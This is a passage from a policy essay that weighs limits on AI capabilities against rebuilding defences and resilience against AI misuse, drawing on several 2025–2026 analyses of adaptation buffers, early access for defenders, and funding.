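They want adaptation as well as limits, partly because limits become less effective over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from others. Limits also block good uses, since a model trained without virology is less useful to scientists fighting disease.

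A limit on AI that stops working over time is most dangerous if defences weaken in the meantime. In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 crimes a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $100 million. A limit on AI that halves the attempts cuts this to $50 million, as would better defences that halve the success rate. But if the government relies on the limit and lets defences weaken until 10% of attempts succeed, the damage rises to $200 million a year once the limit stops working.

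### When the buffer is too short

Toner (2025) points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a regulator can keep track of the most advanced AI because few companies have enough computing power to train it. But keeping a fixed ability away from everyone, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because the cost of copying it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

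Toner would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. If a capability spreads in nine months and the defence against it takes 18 months to put in place, the buffer is nine months too short. If the responsible agency loses a third of its staff and those who remain work no faster, the defence takes 27 months and the shortfall doubles to 18.

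According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability, so that defenders start work before anyone demonstrates it. In the example, a three-month delay and six months' warning would give defenders 18 months, which is just enough for the full team but nine months too few for the depleted one. Restoring the lost staff would save as much time as the delay and the warning combined.

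Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short. Somebody could find a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Several threats could also arrive together. If the same team needs 18 months to build a defence against each of three threats, the last defence will be ready after four and a half years.

### One chokepoint or many defenders

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, made a broader case against limits in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that keeping dangerous AI away from attackers relies on a single chokepoint, which could fail if a breakthrough made training cheap. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations and works wherever the attack comes from. When worms first spread across the internet, for example, governments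 left computers unrestricted, while software companies improved their products and paid people to report flaws. Defenders also adopted the automated flaw-finding tools that attackers could use.

They also worry that keeping a capability out of reach for years would require a government to control downloadable models, license releases and perhaps restrict researchers' movements. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

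Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest where defences are declining. They concede that decades of added vetoes and procedure have "hobbled" American state capacity, yet resilience needs legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to act together. They conclude that the country should fix its ordinary policymaking, which is reasonable but would take a long time. Resilience can also depend on a single organisation. Thousands of American local governments relied on one warning service, which lost most of its members after its federal funding stopped.

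Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who they say accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. Thompson's position seems less definite than that. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises their original essay as one of the wisest pieces on AI, then asks what would follow if it were wrong. They quote Thompson's sentence about extraordinary regulations more fully in a note, where it begins "I can understand a plan". Thompson uses the same words about a plan to treat AI as normal and export advanced chips to China. Kapoor and Narayanan infer support for restrictions from Thompson's conclusion that AI is abnormal, and they acknowledge that Thompson's essay leaves those restrictions vague.

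### If resilience comes too late

People who expect AI to advance very quickly have a stronger reply. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn most arguments about what AI cannot do. A buffer of a few months would then be useless against a capability that takes years to prepare for. Toner's argument concerns people who misuse AI, so it does not cover this case. Societies have much less experience with machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is less confident that adapting would work against such machines.

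Resilience is also unproven against severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Remedies are no use against irreversible harm, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage could become permanent if institutions fail to act even briefly.

Waiting to see whether defences hold is also risky. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. Advanced chips are spreading to more countries, and researchers keep publishing ways to train one model across many sites. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

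Limits on computing power also have to get stricter to stay effective. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous capability, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller facilities. Finding hidden facilities is the part of enforcement most likely to fail.

*The Closing Window* concedes that nobody knows how far chips can spread before restraint becomes impossible, or how to tell when a model is too dangerous. This uncertainty is a poor reason to stop AI development today, but a better one to preserve the ability to stop it, for example by recording where large numbers of chips are. Keeping such records costs much less than a halt, and starting them later would be hard.

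### How long can restrictions hold?

An economic model from the research organisation RAND supports parts of both positions. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people and organisations as acquiring a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more of them want it, and enforcing restrictions on it may eventually take more effort than the authorities can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

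In an illustration with invented numbers, ten untrustworthy groups can afford a dangerous capability today, and their number doubles every year as the cost halves. An agency can watch 80 of them, so the restriction holds for three years. Export controls that make the capability four times as expensive add two years. A monitoring tool that lets the same staff watch eight times as many groups adds three. Losing half the inspectors takes one year away.

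Limits on AI capabilities also depend on defensive capacity, because somebody has to inspect, investigate and prosecute. A government that has let its agencies decline cannot make up for it just by passing stricter rules.

Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences around the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce even after the models are widely available. For instance, an attacker may be able to download a model that can help with biology but still need a company to make the DNA.

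### Giving defenders the model first

Another approach is to let defenders use a new model before attackers can get anything similar, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI gives approved defenders tiered access to a model built for cyber security. Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "differential access" for a broader approach that also includes actively getting defensive AI to the people who need it. Early access gives defenders time to find flaws, write fixes and distribute them. That time helps less if nobody is free to do the work, and most of the flaws found through Glasswing have no recorded fix.

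Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates when the head start is real. Defenders have to put their protection in place before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, and before the developer releases its own to the public. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years, then:

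chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

The average time each side needs, in years, is one divided by its rate. The first row below uses the rates in Commey's illustrative baseline, and the last row is another of Commey's examples. The middle two rows apply the same formula to slower defenders.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Chance with a one-year head start | Chance if the developer never releases the model |
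|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 70% | 72% |
| 10 months | 13 months | 51% | 57% |
| 24 months | 13 months | 26% | 34% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 11% | 11% |

When defenders take 24 months instead of five, their chance of success falls from 70% to 26%, and keeping the model private forever raises it by only eight percentage points. In the last row, a longer head start makes almost no difference.

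Withholding a model can delay defenders more than skilled attackers. At the baseline rates, a state or a well-organised gang has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, while an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. But it would also help amateur criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model, and the harm they do could outweigh the benefit to defenders.

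Commey compares permanent control of an AI model, a head start followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Permanent control does well when many amateurs would misuse the model and skilled attackers are slow to replace it. But it is best in 8% of cases when Commey varies the assumptions narrowly and in 32% when they vary widely. Because the result depends on the assumptions, the analysis is better for finding out what to measure than for choosing a policy.

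Ee and Kraprayoon use China's experience with COVID-19 to warn about wasted time. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but too few elderly people received vaccines, and those vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

They propose that governments avoid the same mistake in cyber security by choosing whom to help first, turning models into tools that a hospital or waterworks can use, and sending engineers to install them. Helping large cloud and security providers would reach the most customers quickly, while helping the operators of water, power and transport would prevent the worst damage, especially where repairs take days. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them. All of this takes staff and money, so early access can only supplement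 a working defence.

### Countries with less protection

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets a risk threshold for downloadable models that depends on how resilient a society is. The framework, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats a release as too risky when the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they would use it together exceed what society can absorb. A release that looks safe in a rich country may therefore be dangerous in a poorer one.

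The difference can be large under the earlier single-barrier formula. Attackers with an ability of 2 who make 1,000 attempts a year would succeed about once in 22 years against a utility with a defence of 12, but about once every 13 months against one with a defence of 9.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and offer no scale for resilience. They refer to "the receiving society", but a downloadable model reaches every society at once. Blocking downloads in a country with weak defences would not protect it, because attackers can work from anywhere. Setting the threshold for the least protected country would protect it, but could stop nearly every release of a capable model.

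Poorer countries would also lose from that. Tse and colleagues note that people can run downloadable models without a reliable internet connection, adapt them to neglected languages and keep sensitive data at home. Relying on a foreign company's hosted model is also risky. A July 2026 Lawfare article argued that the US Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 had damaged trust among users around the world, even though the department reversed it.

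Countries with low state capacity are not always highly exposed to AI. A waterworks with hand-operated valves, for example, gives a remote attacker little to target. But a country with few electrical engineers may take much longer to restore a modern power grid after a successful attack, and one with a weak health service may take much longer to control an outbreak, however it began.

So far, help has gone mainly to those already well protected. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. They also say that OpenAI's proposal to extend its programme to allied democracies could leave out many of the countries that need it most.

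Rich governments have a selfish reason to do more to strengthen defences at home and abroad. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience is a national advantage, because a country that suffers less damage from AI keeps more of the benefits. Jackson adds that resilience matters more when damage spreads easily. An attack on one country can spread to many others, as NotPetya did, so helping a weakly defended country can also protect the country that pays for the help.

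### Who should pay?

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, while much of the extra load falls on hospitals, local governments and public agencies. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that the reach of companies' products makes society more vulnerable, and that companies can reduce this vulnerability, for example by giving users more control over AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies. But taxpayers and patients will have to pay for it if developers don't.

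In Commey's model, a private developer weighs its profit against only the part of the harm that it has to bear. If a release would earn $100 million and do $1 billion of harm, a developer that bears 5% of the harm counts it as $50 million and goes ahead. The release stops being profitable only when the developer bears more than 10%. (It could still be good for society if other people gain enough from the model.)

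Developers should not have to pay for a government's own cuts. One fair rule would be for each side to pay to offset the change it caused. Suppose a public team can examine 110 alerts a week and receives 100. Cuts then reduce its capacity to 100, and a new model raises the number of alerts to 130. If the government pays to restore capacity for ten alerts and the developer pays to add capacity for 30, the team can examine 140 and again has ten to spare.

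Nobody may be able to tell which model caused the extra alerts. Many attackers using Artex chose cheap models from DeepSeek, which an American or British levy might not cover. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. Some of the extra load is also useful, such as reports of real flaws. Large developers could instead pay into a shared fund according to how many people use their models, which would avoid having to trace each attack. An independent body could spend the money on the defenders whose load is growing fastest.

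Others could contribute alongside developers. Bernardi and colleagues want money from governments, philanthropists and companies, while Ee and Kraprayoon suggest banks and pension funds, which would lose heavily if attackers undermined the software they depend on. Funding also takes time to have an effect, so a fund that starts paying after a release cannot supply trained staff on the day the alerts arrive.

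### Measures that both sides can support

Kapoor and Narayanan already agree on several points with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes very rapid advances in AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, both groups support independent audits, public safety reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that using AI for defence can build resilience.

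Several other measures make sense under both views:

- Filling vacant posts in cyber security and public health helps whether AI advances slowly or quickly, and also helps against attacks and outbreaks that do not involve AI.
- Screening orders for synthetic DNA works even if every model is freely available.
- Keeping hospitals and water supplies running without their computers limits the damage from any attack, including one by an AI system.
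- Removing dangerous material from a model's training data lasts longer than teaching the model to refuse, because users cannot simply switch the knowledge back on. Tse and colleagues caution that an attacker can still give the model the missing information.

People on both sides also support short delays. Toner welcomes the current gap between private and downloadable models, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Z.AI used such a delay for its GLM-5.3 model. It let selected security partners test the model first, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights last.

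The sides have to choose between limiting AI and rebuilding defences when a limit would last for years, such as a ban on downloadable models above a certain capability, a licence for every powerful model or a halt to some research. Someone who expects AI soon to exceed any defence people can build has reason to accept the drawbacks of such limits, even if they hold only for a while. People who expect slower progress would rather keep the benefits of open models and put political effort into helping defenders.

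Declining defences make an immediate release more dangerous, but they also make a long restriction harder to enforce and a delay easier to waste. Evidence of decline therefore does not settle whether society should limit AI capabilities or rebuild its defences. Because a delay can be wasted, a government that asks for six months should be able to name the work that defenders will finish in that time and who will do it.
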